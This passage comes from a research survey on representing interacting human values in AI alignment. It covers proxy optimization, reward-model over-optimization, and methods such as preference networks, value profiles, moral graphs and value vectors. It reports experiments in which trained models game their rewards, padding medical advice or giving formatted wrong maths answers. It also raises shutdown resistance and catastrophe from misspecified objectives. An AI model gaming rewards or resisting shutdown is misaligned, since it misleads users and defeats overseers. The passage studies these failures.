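In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth finds the conditions of the second theorem too weak to show that the person ends up worse off than at the start, because the omitted attributes may not be able to fall far enough. Neth also finds them too strong, because they exclude any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's alternative condition is that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Complete optimization then leaves the person worse off, though neither theory predicts how soon the harm arrives. If the care home's predictor counted only safety, Neth's condition would hold, since every division without freedom is worth 0.

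These theorems don't cover the linear predictor, which includes both attributes but combines them wrongly. Neth treats a proxy that uses all the right features in too simple a formula as a separate kind. The harm from it depends more on which options are available. Suppose safety and freedom each became more expensive as the home bought more of them, so that their squares could add up to at most 52. The home could still just afford (4, 6). A system that ignored freedom would spend everything on safety and reach (7.2, 0), worth 0. The linear predictor would give its highest score to (6, 4), which is worth 24, the same as now. Under either constraint, a system spends nothing on an attribute its predictor omits, but it still spends something on one with too low a weight if buying more of the other becomes expensive enough.

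The proof wouldn't apply even if the product of safety and freedom counted as an omitted attribute. It requires that the robot can reduce an omitted attribute without changing the ones in its objective, but the product can't fall unless safety or freedom changes.

### Average error, regret and caution

Subtracting 24 from the linear score makes it agree with the true worth at (4, 6). Its error is then (safety − 4)², which is at most 1 for divisions with 3 to 5 units of safety but 36 at (10, 0). If one in every 10,000 test cases were (10, 0), that case would add only 0.0036 to the average error. A system that maximizes the score would still choose (10, 0) every time. Researchers call the resulting loss regret. It is the best achievable true worth minus the true worth of the system's choice, which comes to 25 in this example.

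A low average error therefore can't guarantee low regret by itself. A guarantee also requires an assumption about coverage, which is how well the available answers or data include the good options. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies best-of-N, a simple method in which a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. The paper shows that the best true reward any method can reach in this setting depends on the original system's coverage of good answers and on the reward model's mean squared error. Best-of-N can fall short of this limit, but the paper's own method reaches it through pessimism, which means discounting scores that may be too high.

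In the care home, suppose the developer keeps two predictors that fit the residents' answers about small changes about equally well. One is linear and the other multiplies safety by freedom. The linear predictor gives (10, 0) a score of 36 and the other gives it 0, so a system that goes by the lower of the two scores will choose (5, 5). But if all the predictors were linear, with slightly different weights, they would all rank (10, 0) first, and the developer could easily mistake their agreement for certainty. Caution about the score helps with a missing interaction only if at least one candidate predictor can represent that interaction.

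Whether optimization does harm also depends on how a predictor's errors relate to true worth. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), optimization does no harm if the errors are independent of true worth and extremely large errors are rare enough. The reward models examined in the paper did not make such extreme errors, but earlier experiments had found that optimizing reward models can do harm. The paper suggests that the errors in those experiments depended on true worth. A predictor that omits an interaction between values can have errors of this kind. In the care home, as safety rises from 5 to 10, the linear predictor's error grows from 1 to 36 while true worth falls from 25 to 0.

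### Measuring over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when raising the predicted score of a system's answers lowers their true worth. Measuring it with human judges would be expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual alternative, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced in a study of scaling. A large "gold" reward model labels pairs of answers in place of people. A smaller reward model learns from those labels, a system optimizes the smaller model's score, and the researchers then score the result with the gold model.

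Researchers usually plot the gold score against KL divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of a system's answers differs from the original system's. Gao and his co-authors found that the gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the divergence, and later declined. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes.

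In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and applied best-of-N with N up to 8,192.

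The highest gold score a system reached before over-optimization set in grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since the square root of the logarithm is only 40% larger for 300,000 comparisons than for 600. Growth was about as slow in a second version, where random mistakes changed a third of the labels. For the smallest model, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

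We can't tell from these results what kind of mistake the reward models made, because a small model can differ from a large one in many ways at once, including which attributes it detects and how it combines them. The theory behind the formula also treats the true worth of each answer as an independent random number, so it doesn't account for values that interact. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

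### Limiting the departure from a reference policy

The most common remedy is to penalize or cap the KL divergence from a reference policy, which is usually the system as it was before this stage of training. This keeps the system's answers close to those the reward model learned from. In the care home, a system allowed to move only 1 unit of money would reach (5, 5). With a limit of 2 units it would gain nothing, and with a higher limit it would do harm. The right limit depends on the size of the predictor's errors, which the developer doesn't know.

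Aouad and colleagues conclude that the limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data justifies the same small increase. Their rule doesn't give a single limit that works for every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports experiments without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, in which a model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimized severely at divergences that caused no immediate collapse in a smaller model and a larger one.

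A KL limit restricts how much more often a system gives an answer than the original system does, but not how extreme the answer is. If the original system proposes (10, 0) once in 100 attempts, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 proposals will select it 63% of the time. The standard formula gives a KL divergence of about 3.6 for this method, compared with 8.0 for choosing the best of 8,192. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that the limit doesn't solve the problem if a reward model makes enormous errors too often. A system can then raise its average score a great deal by giving a few hugely overrated answers slightly more often.

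Limiting how far the system can move from its starting point also rules out good options that are far away. If the care home had started at (1, 9), worth 9, a limit of 1 unit would have let it reach only (2, 8), worth 16, although an option worth 25 was available.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a related argument for limiting a system's capabilities in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, misspecified objective brings about a catastrophe, although simple or even random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

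### Collecting fresh judgements

Developers can also ask people about the new options a system has found, retrain the predictor and optimize again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters in place of people. In each round, the gold model compared the current system's answers to 1,000 instructions, and a new reward model learned from those comparisons.

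In the first round, the gold score became negative once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences in the main comparisons. Keeping the preference data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Restarting from the original system in each round was also safest, because systems that had over-optimized badly seldom recovered. The reward models had at most 160 million parameters, so the numbers may not apply to modern systems.

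Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from successive rounds. Averaging their scores worked no better than using the newest model alone. The more cautious method of taking the lowest score worked much better with larger reward models than with smaller ones, and by the fourth round its results were close to those from keeping all the data.

Fresh judgements may not be enough if the predictor can't represent them. At (10, 0), the care home's residents would say that extra freedom is worth 10 a unit and extra safety is worth nothing. A new linear predictor fitted only to those answers would move the home to (0, 10), and the next predictor would move it back. If the home could move only 1 unit per round, it would reach (5, 5) and stay there. Alternatively, the developer could keep the judgements from every round and fit a predictor that allows for the interaction between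 freedom and safety.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove something similar for omitted attributes. If a person keeps updating the objective so that it always contains the attributes that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they require, and the robot leaves all other attributes unchanged, utility rises to its maximum. Their proof assumes smooth functions, diminishing returns and the condition from their second theorem. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and people usually simplify the objective because doing so is difficult. Neth more modestly suggests stopping the system whenever things get worse. That avoids detailed measurement, but someone has to notice the decline, which may come late or have another cause, and the system has to be one that people can switch off without it resisting.

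### Experiments that change how criteria combine

Testing whether a missing interaction causes over-optimization would require changing only how a score combines its components. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closest to such a test. The researchers used rubrics to train models to give medical advice. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. In the ordinary method, the reward is the weighted sum of the criteria an answer meets, so an answer that misses an emergency can make up the lost points with harmless extras, such as a reminder to drink water.

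Training a model with 4 billion parameters this way raised its score on criteria of the same kind from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors had written about whether the answer was appropriate. It replied to "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

The researchers then grouped the same criteria, word for word, and gave credit for a group only if an answer met every criterion in it. This made the criteria interact and recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, whereas shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. The researchers had also altered answers from the untrained model to test how each reward changed. Mentioning a concrete item without analysing it raised the additive reward by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped one by 0.3. Deleting the key advice lowered both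 by less than a point, so grouping removed the reward for padding but added little penalty for leaving out what mattered.

This is good evidence that adding up criteria can cause over-optimization, but weaker evidence that the groups captured the right interactions, because having the judge score the whole list at once recovered slightly more of the loss, nearly 40%. Some of the harm also came from missing attributes, since no criterion penalized burying the main advice or recommending a needless risky test. The full method adds clauses against such failures, but the model trained with it scored 36.8 on appropriateness, still well below the untrained model. Language models did all the scoring, so doctors might judge the answers differently.

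Optimizing a weighted sum can also go wrong even when the sum's maximum is in the right place. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model equally for answering mathematics problems correctly, using the correct format and keeping to a length limit. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. A correct answer that met the format and length requirements would have earned all three points, but the model settled into earning the two easier points with short, correctly formatted wrong answers. The researchers' remedy shifts weight towards whichever reward is lagging. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 61% with this method, compared with 38% with fixed weights. But the remedy still uses a weighted sum, so its success doesn't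 show that the original sum failed because it left out an interaction between the rewards.

In drug design, *C-MORAL* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for the average of several molecular properties led it to improve the easy ones at the expense of others, and that non-linear combinations kept them in balance. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) gives a general reason to expect this imbalance: several slightly positive rewards can offset one that is dangerously low. A non-linear score may correct this through diminishing returns, interaction or both, so these results don't separate the two effects.

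In all these experiments, researchers chose the rule for combining the scores. To test preference predictors directly, researchers could train two reward models on the same human judgements, one that can only add up values and one that can also represent interactions between them. Both models should allow for diminishing returns. Researchers would then optimize a system against each model and ask people to judge the results. No one appears to have published an experiment of this kind.

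## Models built to represent relations between values

Some researchers build relations between values into a model instead of hoping that a flexible predictor will learn them from people's choices. They have to decide which relation to represent, because a format that suits interaction may be unable to represent instrumental dependence.

### Preferences that depend on circumstances

A conditional preference network represents how a person's preference about one attribute of an option can depend on its other attributes. Craig Boutilier and colleagues set out the theory in a 2004 paper. The network has a node for each attribute, and an arrow runs from A to B if the person's preference about B depends on A. Each node has a short table of the person's preferences about that attribute, all else being equal.

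Suppose the old woman from the care example would rather live in her own flat than in a care home, other things being equal. In the flat she wants a phone call every night to check on her, but in a care home, where staff are nearby, she would rather sleep undisturbed. The network has an arrow from "where she lives" to "nightly checks", and these three preferences rank all four arrangements from best to worst: the flat with checks, the flat without checks, the care home without checks, and the care home with checks. No additive score can reproduce this ranking, because nightly checks would need a positive weight in the flat and a negative one in the care home.

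Such networks can be very compact. If ten yes-or-no attributes each mattered independently, ten statements would describe a person's preferences over 1,024 combinations. An attribute that depends on five others needs 32 statements. Finding out which attributes depend on which is harder. To be certain that a preference about one attribute never reverses, a researcher might have to check it in all 512 combinations of the other nine. Everyday choices seldom provide such checks, because the options usually differ in more than one respect.

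A conditional preference network also has no numbers. In the original example, the woman always prefers more safety and more freedom, so her network has two nodes and no arrow between them. It doesn't show how the two values interact, and it doesn't specify whether she prefers safety alone to freedom alone. These networks capture only interactions strong enough to reverse a preference.

### Adding a few interactions to a sum

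A generalized additive model can represent the size of an interaction. It adds up functions that each depend on one attribute or a small group of attributes. For the old woman, the model gives 4 points for safety, 3 for freedom and another 3 for having both. Statisticians often reserve the name for models with one attribute per function, and decision theorists call the version with overlapping groups "generalized additive independence".

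Suppose she also values company, which is worth 2 if the staff decide whom she sees and 5 if she decides. The model then needs 2 points for company and 3 for company combined with freedom, so having all three is worth 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 15. It has no term for safety combined with company. This can be tested, because it implies that, with her freedom held fixed, she would be indifferent between two gambles that gave her the same chance of safety and the same chance of company.

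The number of possible terms grows quickly as a model includes interactions among more values. If each of Schwartz's 19 values is either present or absent, there are 19 weights for single values, 171 for pairs and 969 for triples. A model that allowed every combination would have 524,287 terms. If each value had five levels instead of two, the pairs alone would need 2,736 weights.

Measuring each interaction also takes more data than measuring a single weight. If the woman rated the four arrangements of safety and freedom equally often and with equal random error, the estimated interaction would have twice the standard error of safety's estimated average effect. The interaction is also smaller (3, compared with an average effect of 5.5), so estimating it with the same relative precision would take about 13 times as many ratings.

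Researchers must therefore choose a few interactions to include. Agrawal and colleagues did this for the Moral Machine, and the kidney-allocation models that learn a separate rule for each feature are of the same kind. But Agrawal and colleagues had data on millions of choices to guide them, and nobody has that much data on one person's values.

### Inferring goals and beliefs together

Unlike either format, Bayesian inverse planning represents a person's beliefs about how one thing leads to another. It is the method behind the theory-of-mind models that de Font-Reaulx wants to extend. It runs a model of planning in reverse, starting with a list of possible goals and beliefs and a prior probability for each combination.

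Suppose Ben took a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Beforehand, there was a 90% chance that he wanted tuna and a 10% chance that he wanted anchovies. Independently of what he wanted, there was a 20% chance that he would mistake the can for tuna. He takes a can 90% of the time if he thinks it holds what he wants, and 5% of the time otherwise.

| Ben wants | Ben thinks the can holds | Probability before | Chance of taking it | Probability after |
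|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna | Tuna | 18% | 90% | 60% |
| Tuna | Anchovies | 72% | 5% | 13% |
| Anchovies | Tuna | 2% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Anchovies | Anchovies | 8% | 90% | 27% |

The system calculates a 73% probability that Ben wants tuna and took the can by mistake. If he then reads the label and puts the can back, that probability can rise to almost 100%. But the result depends heavily on the priors. With equal priors for the two fish, the probability that he wanted tuna would be only 23% after he took the can.

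Psychologists have tested such models against human judgement. In a 2017 study by Chris Baker and colleagues, participants watched a student walk past one food truck to see which truck was parked round the corner, then turn back. People tend to infer that the student was hoping for a truck that wasn't there, and the model makes the same inference.

These systems need few observations, but they take a great deal of computation. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) add in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that people usually have to specify the priors and the list of hypotheses by hand, and that the computation required grows exponentially when several agents interact. AutoToM, a newer system, uses a language model to propose the goals and beliefs, then applies inverse planning to them.

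Jha and colleagues instead leave out goals and beliefs. Their system, ROTE, uses a language model to write short computer programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, and gives more weight to the programs that fit it better. ROTE predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than competing methods, including AutoToM, and predicted people's moves in a simple grid game as accurately as human observers did. The simulated agents in that game followed ten routines that the researchers had written as programs, which favours a method that looks for programs. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat accurate prediction as evidence that a system understands why people act.

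These systems already do something close to what de Font-Reaulx proposes, which is to infer values from other values. If an agent wants to get through a locked door, the planner works out that the agent will want the key. But the designers usually supply the door, the key and the fact that the key opens the door. To infer that a stranger would dislike a scorpion in the bedroom, a system needs broad knowledge of what people believe about the world, and it has to consider outcomes that nobody listed for it. Language models could perhaps supply both the knowledge and the outcomes, but no one appears to have published a system that does this and tested it on people's values.

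### Learning what a value means and how much it counts

Other methods learn what each value means before learning how much people care about it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this meaning a grounding, a function that measures how far an option promotes a value. In its example, a driver choosing between two routes gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability.

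| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway, although she gives efficiency more weight than sustainability and the city route is more efficient. She would take the city route only if efficiency had more than 2.67 times the weight of sustainability. According to the paper, such weights depend on the units of measurement, so calling one value "twice as important" as another means little without knowing how the model measures time and fuel.

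The method learns groundings from experts who compare options on one value at a time, then learns each agent's weights from that agent's choices. This gives it separate evidence about each value, which an ordinary reward model lacks. The method also assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value. The paper acknowledges that people may not. For example, one person may take fairness to mean balanced give and take, while another takes it to mean an equal division of work.

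The method assumes that an agent's overall score is a weighted sum, which the paper acknowledges "limits the possible value systems that agents might hold". The assumption rules out interactions between values, and agents who would rather demote a value than promote it. The practical reason for the restriction is that a weighted sum makes the score of a whole journey the sum of the scores of its steps, which standard learning algorithms can handle. Allowing interactions would also mean deciding whether the old woman gets any of the extra worth of being both safe and free if she is safe but not free on Monday and free but not safe on Tuesday.

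The paper tested the method on two simulated tasks, one about firefighting and the other about choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the route task, correlations between the values across routes, not across people, made an agent's weights harder to learn. For example, if the quickest routes also burn the least fuel, a driver's choices won't show which of the two she cares about. The paper hypothesizes that such a model can represent the results of human deliberation well enough, and leaves testing this with real people to future work.

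Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to groups. All agents share one grounding, and an algorithm sorts them into clusters, each with its own weights. The method needs many answers because each agent gives an overall preference and a separate judgement on every value for each pair of options, or eleven answers per pair if there are ten values. The tests again used artificial environments.

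Clusters could reveal how values correlate across people, such as a group that gives safety a high weight and freedom a low one. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues require each cluster's weights to sum to 1. With two values, a cluster that gives safety more weight must give freedom less, even if its members care more than other people about both. With three values whose weights have equal variance across clusters, the average correlation between weights must be −0.5. These correlations therefore partly reflect the model's constraint rather than how people's values are related.

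### Schwartz's circle as a built-in structure

A developer can also take the relations between values from a psychological theory. Yeste and Rosso tested whether Schwartz's circle helps a program recognize which of his 19 values a sentence expresses. They trained a language model on 44,758 labelled sentences to give each value a probability. A separate decoder then used these probabilities to choose a set of values for each sentence, adding a small bonus for choosing neighbouring values together and subtracting a penalty for choosing opposite ones.

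The researchers ran the same decoder with the values in random order around the circle, and with relations taken from how often values occurred together in the training sentences. They measured accuracy by macro-F1, which penalizes both missed values and false detections and equals 1 for perfect results. They also measured how well the output fitted Schwartz's circle, using a "geometry cost" that combines three statistics about where the program's mistakes fall.

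| Decoder | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | Geometry cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2934 | 0.5634 |
| Relations from the training data | 0.2935 | 0.5628 |
| Randomly ordered circle | 0.2935 | 0.5625 |
| Schwartz's circle | 0.2943 | 0.5480 |

Schwartz's order beat the random order on geometry cost in all five repetitions, but not on accuracy against human labels, which is the independent check. The geometry cost result is limited support for the circle because the cost is defined by that circle, which gives a decoder that favours sets of values fitting it an advantage over one that uses a scrambled circle. The result does show that the decoder works as Yeste and Rosso designed it to.

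Building the circle into the training instead worked no better than using a random order, on either kind of measure. Describing the circle in the prompt of a language model with 72 billion parameters lowered its geometry cost but slightly reduced its accuracy. Neither result is strong evidence against Schwartz's theory, because only about 6% of the test sentences expressed more than one value, so relations between values could explain little. Yeste and Rosso also caution that a sentence expressing a value doesn't prove that its author holds that value.

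### Profiles in numbers and in words

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, gave language models a person's scores on a questionnaire about Schwartz's 19 values, so that the models' advice would reflect that person's priorities. They used scenarios in which values conflict and 152 profiles of real Americans. For each scenario, a language model rated how relevant each value was. The system multiplied this rating by the value's importance to the person, relative to that person's average, and put the two highest-scoring values in the prompt, along with relevant values that the person considered unimportant.

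Supplying the selected values worked better than supplying the whole profile. The rank correlation between a person's priorities and the values expressed in the advice was 0.13 without any profile, 0.29 with the full profile and 0.37 with the selected values. Adding a small trained module for each selected value raised the correlation to 0.52. Language models did this scoring. Human raters saw a smaller difference, rating the targeted values 4.62 out of 6 in advice written with the selected values and 4.44 in ordinary advice. The study measured which values the advice expressed, not whether it predicted anyone's choices.

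The selection step lets a value's weight depend on the situation. But it doesn't represent interactions between values. For example, the weight on safety doesn't change with how much freedom the person already has.

A profile in ordinary language could represent far more. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, developed value profiles, which are written descriptions of the values that could have led to someone's judgements. One step compresses examples of a rater's judgements into a description, and another predicts the rater's judgements from that description. The profiles kept over 70% of the predictive information in the examples. Sorting raters into groups by profile predicted their judgements far better than using the same number of demographic groups.

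One sentence in a written profile can express instrumental dependence (the old woman wants freedom because it keeps her strong) or interaction (company matters to her mainly when she chooses it). The woman could also read the profile and correct it. But the 70% figure doesn't show that profiles contain such sentences. A list of what someone cares about, without reasons, might predict most judgements equally well, and the missing 30% could include judgements that depend on links between values. Researchers could test this by changing only the reason in a profile, for example from "because it keeps her strong" to "because she hates being told what to do", and checking whether the predictions change in the right cases.

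### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues doubt that plain text is enough. They argue that a system told to be helpful has to reinterpret the word in every new case, and that the text doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty. Like de Font-Reaulx, they also object that preference orderings leave out why people value things, as when someone values health in order to be there for their children.

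The proposed "thick models of value" restrict what can count as a value and how values connect, much as a grammar restricts sentences without dictating what anyone says. A model might admit only values that people hold as ends in themselves, or require each value to be connected to real practices. It might also require evidence that a new value improves on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission in the old one.

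Their main working example is Moral Graph Elicitation, by Oliver Klingefjord (one of their co-authors) and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, so that they move from slogans to considerations such as whether the girl can talk to mentors she trusts. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. These judgements form a graph, and an algorithm uses it to pick out the values the group considers wisest.

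In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is a good result for a method of making collective decisions, but it doesn't test whether the graph describes anyone's values accurately. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". Their open questions include whether values elicited this way can reliably guide an AI system as users would want, and whether the method works for larger and more diverse populations. The claims that thick models generalize better and resist manipulation therefore rest on arguments so far rather than empirical results.

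The moral graph also leaves out one of the relations that motivated the proposal, because it deliberately excludes values that are merely instrumental. The old woman's wish for freedom as a way of staying strong would not appear in it. The graph's links record which value is wiser in a given situation, not whether one value is a means to another or how they interact. Excluding instrumental values makes sense if the aim is to find out what a community should uphold, but a system would need them to predict how the woman would react to her physiotherapist's news.

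### Keeping values apart inside a model

Some developers try to make a model's values less connected. Training a model to be more helpful can make it less harmless, and the reverse. In *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) address this common problem by training a copy of the model for each value and recording how its parameters change. Each set of changes, called a value vector, can then be added to the original model in any proportion.

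Simply adding the vectors often fails because changes that serve one value can undo changes that serve another. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training for any statistical dependence between a new vector and the earlier ones. They also let each vector's weight vary freely between 0 and 1, whereas earlier methods required the weights to sum to 1. They keep the resulting models that no other model matches or beats on every value.

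| Version | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Vectors added without either technique | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Free weights only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Independence penalty only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both techniques | 1.66 | 0.61 |

The penalty accounts for most of the improvement, which suggests that interference between the vectors was an obstacle. Making the penalty 50 times stronger changed the results only slightly. The model, LLaMA2-7B, is old, and the scores came from reward models built on GPT-2, which is even older. However, GPT-4 also preferred the method's answers in most comparisons. The main tests covered two values at a time, and one additional test covered three.

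This does not imply that helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for people, because Xu and colleagues calculate the penalty from lists of parameters, which describe how to change a model, not what people care about. A listener can set a radio's volume and bass separately, but how much bass she wants may still depend on the volume. Similarly, a system with independent controls for safety and freedom could offer the old woman all four arrangements, but safety and freedom would still be worth more to her together than apart.

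Separate controls might help researchers measure interactions between values, since they could change one value in a model's answers, hold the others fixed and ask people to judge the results. But a developer who sets the strength of each vector separately, by asking how much safety people want and then how much freedom, will ignore the extra worth of the combination. Separate controls could also hide the fact that people want one value as a means to another. A patient who wants honesty because it makes advice trustworthy gains little from a system that becomes more honest but no more trustworthy.

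It is also unclear how far the separation holds in use. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use trained modules that rest on a similar assumption, that several value directions can be added together without trouble, but they warn that values in tension may partly cancel out.

### Data, tests and who decides

The methods ask for different things from people and leave the choice of structure to different parties.

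| Method | Relation it can represent | Main data | Who decides the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional preference network | Interactions that reverse a preference | Comparisons that differ in one respect | The person, through their answers |
| Generalized additive model | Interactions of any size | Many judgements for each interaction | The analyst who picks the terms |
| Bayesian inverse planning | Instrumental dependence | A few actions, plus detailed assumptions | Whoever supplies the goals, beliefs and priors |
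| Value-system learning | Correlation across people, with care | Judgements on each value, plus overall choices | Designers, who fix the values and the weighted sum |
| Circle-based classifier | Compatibility and conflict | Labelled sentences | Schwartz's theory |
| Written value profile | Any of them, if the text states it | A person's past judgements | The model that writes the profile |
| Moral graph | Which value is wiser in a situation | Interviews | Participants, within the designers' format |
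| Separate value vectors | None | A set of comparisons for each value | Developers |

Building assumptions about how values relate into a model reduces the data it needs, but can also prevent the data from correcting a mistaken assumption. For example, a weighted sum of values cannot represent an interaction between them, however many of a person's choices it is fitted to. A written profile can describe almost any relation between values, so it rules out very little until someone turns it into predictions.

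Models are easiest to refute when they imply something definite about one person. A person's choice between gambles can contradict a generalized additive model, and a change in their beliefs can contradict an inverse planner's explanation of their actions. The moral graph is harder to check because nobody has an independent record of which value is wiser.

Other researchers could use a control like Yeste and Rosso's random circle with little extra work. They could scramble the relations in a model, refit everything else and compare how well the two versions predict new choices. In the old woman's model, for instance, they could replace the interaction between safety and freedom with one between safety and company. If the scrambled version predicted her new choices as well as the original did, either the original relations would be wrong or the choices would be too few or too similar to reveal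 them.
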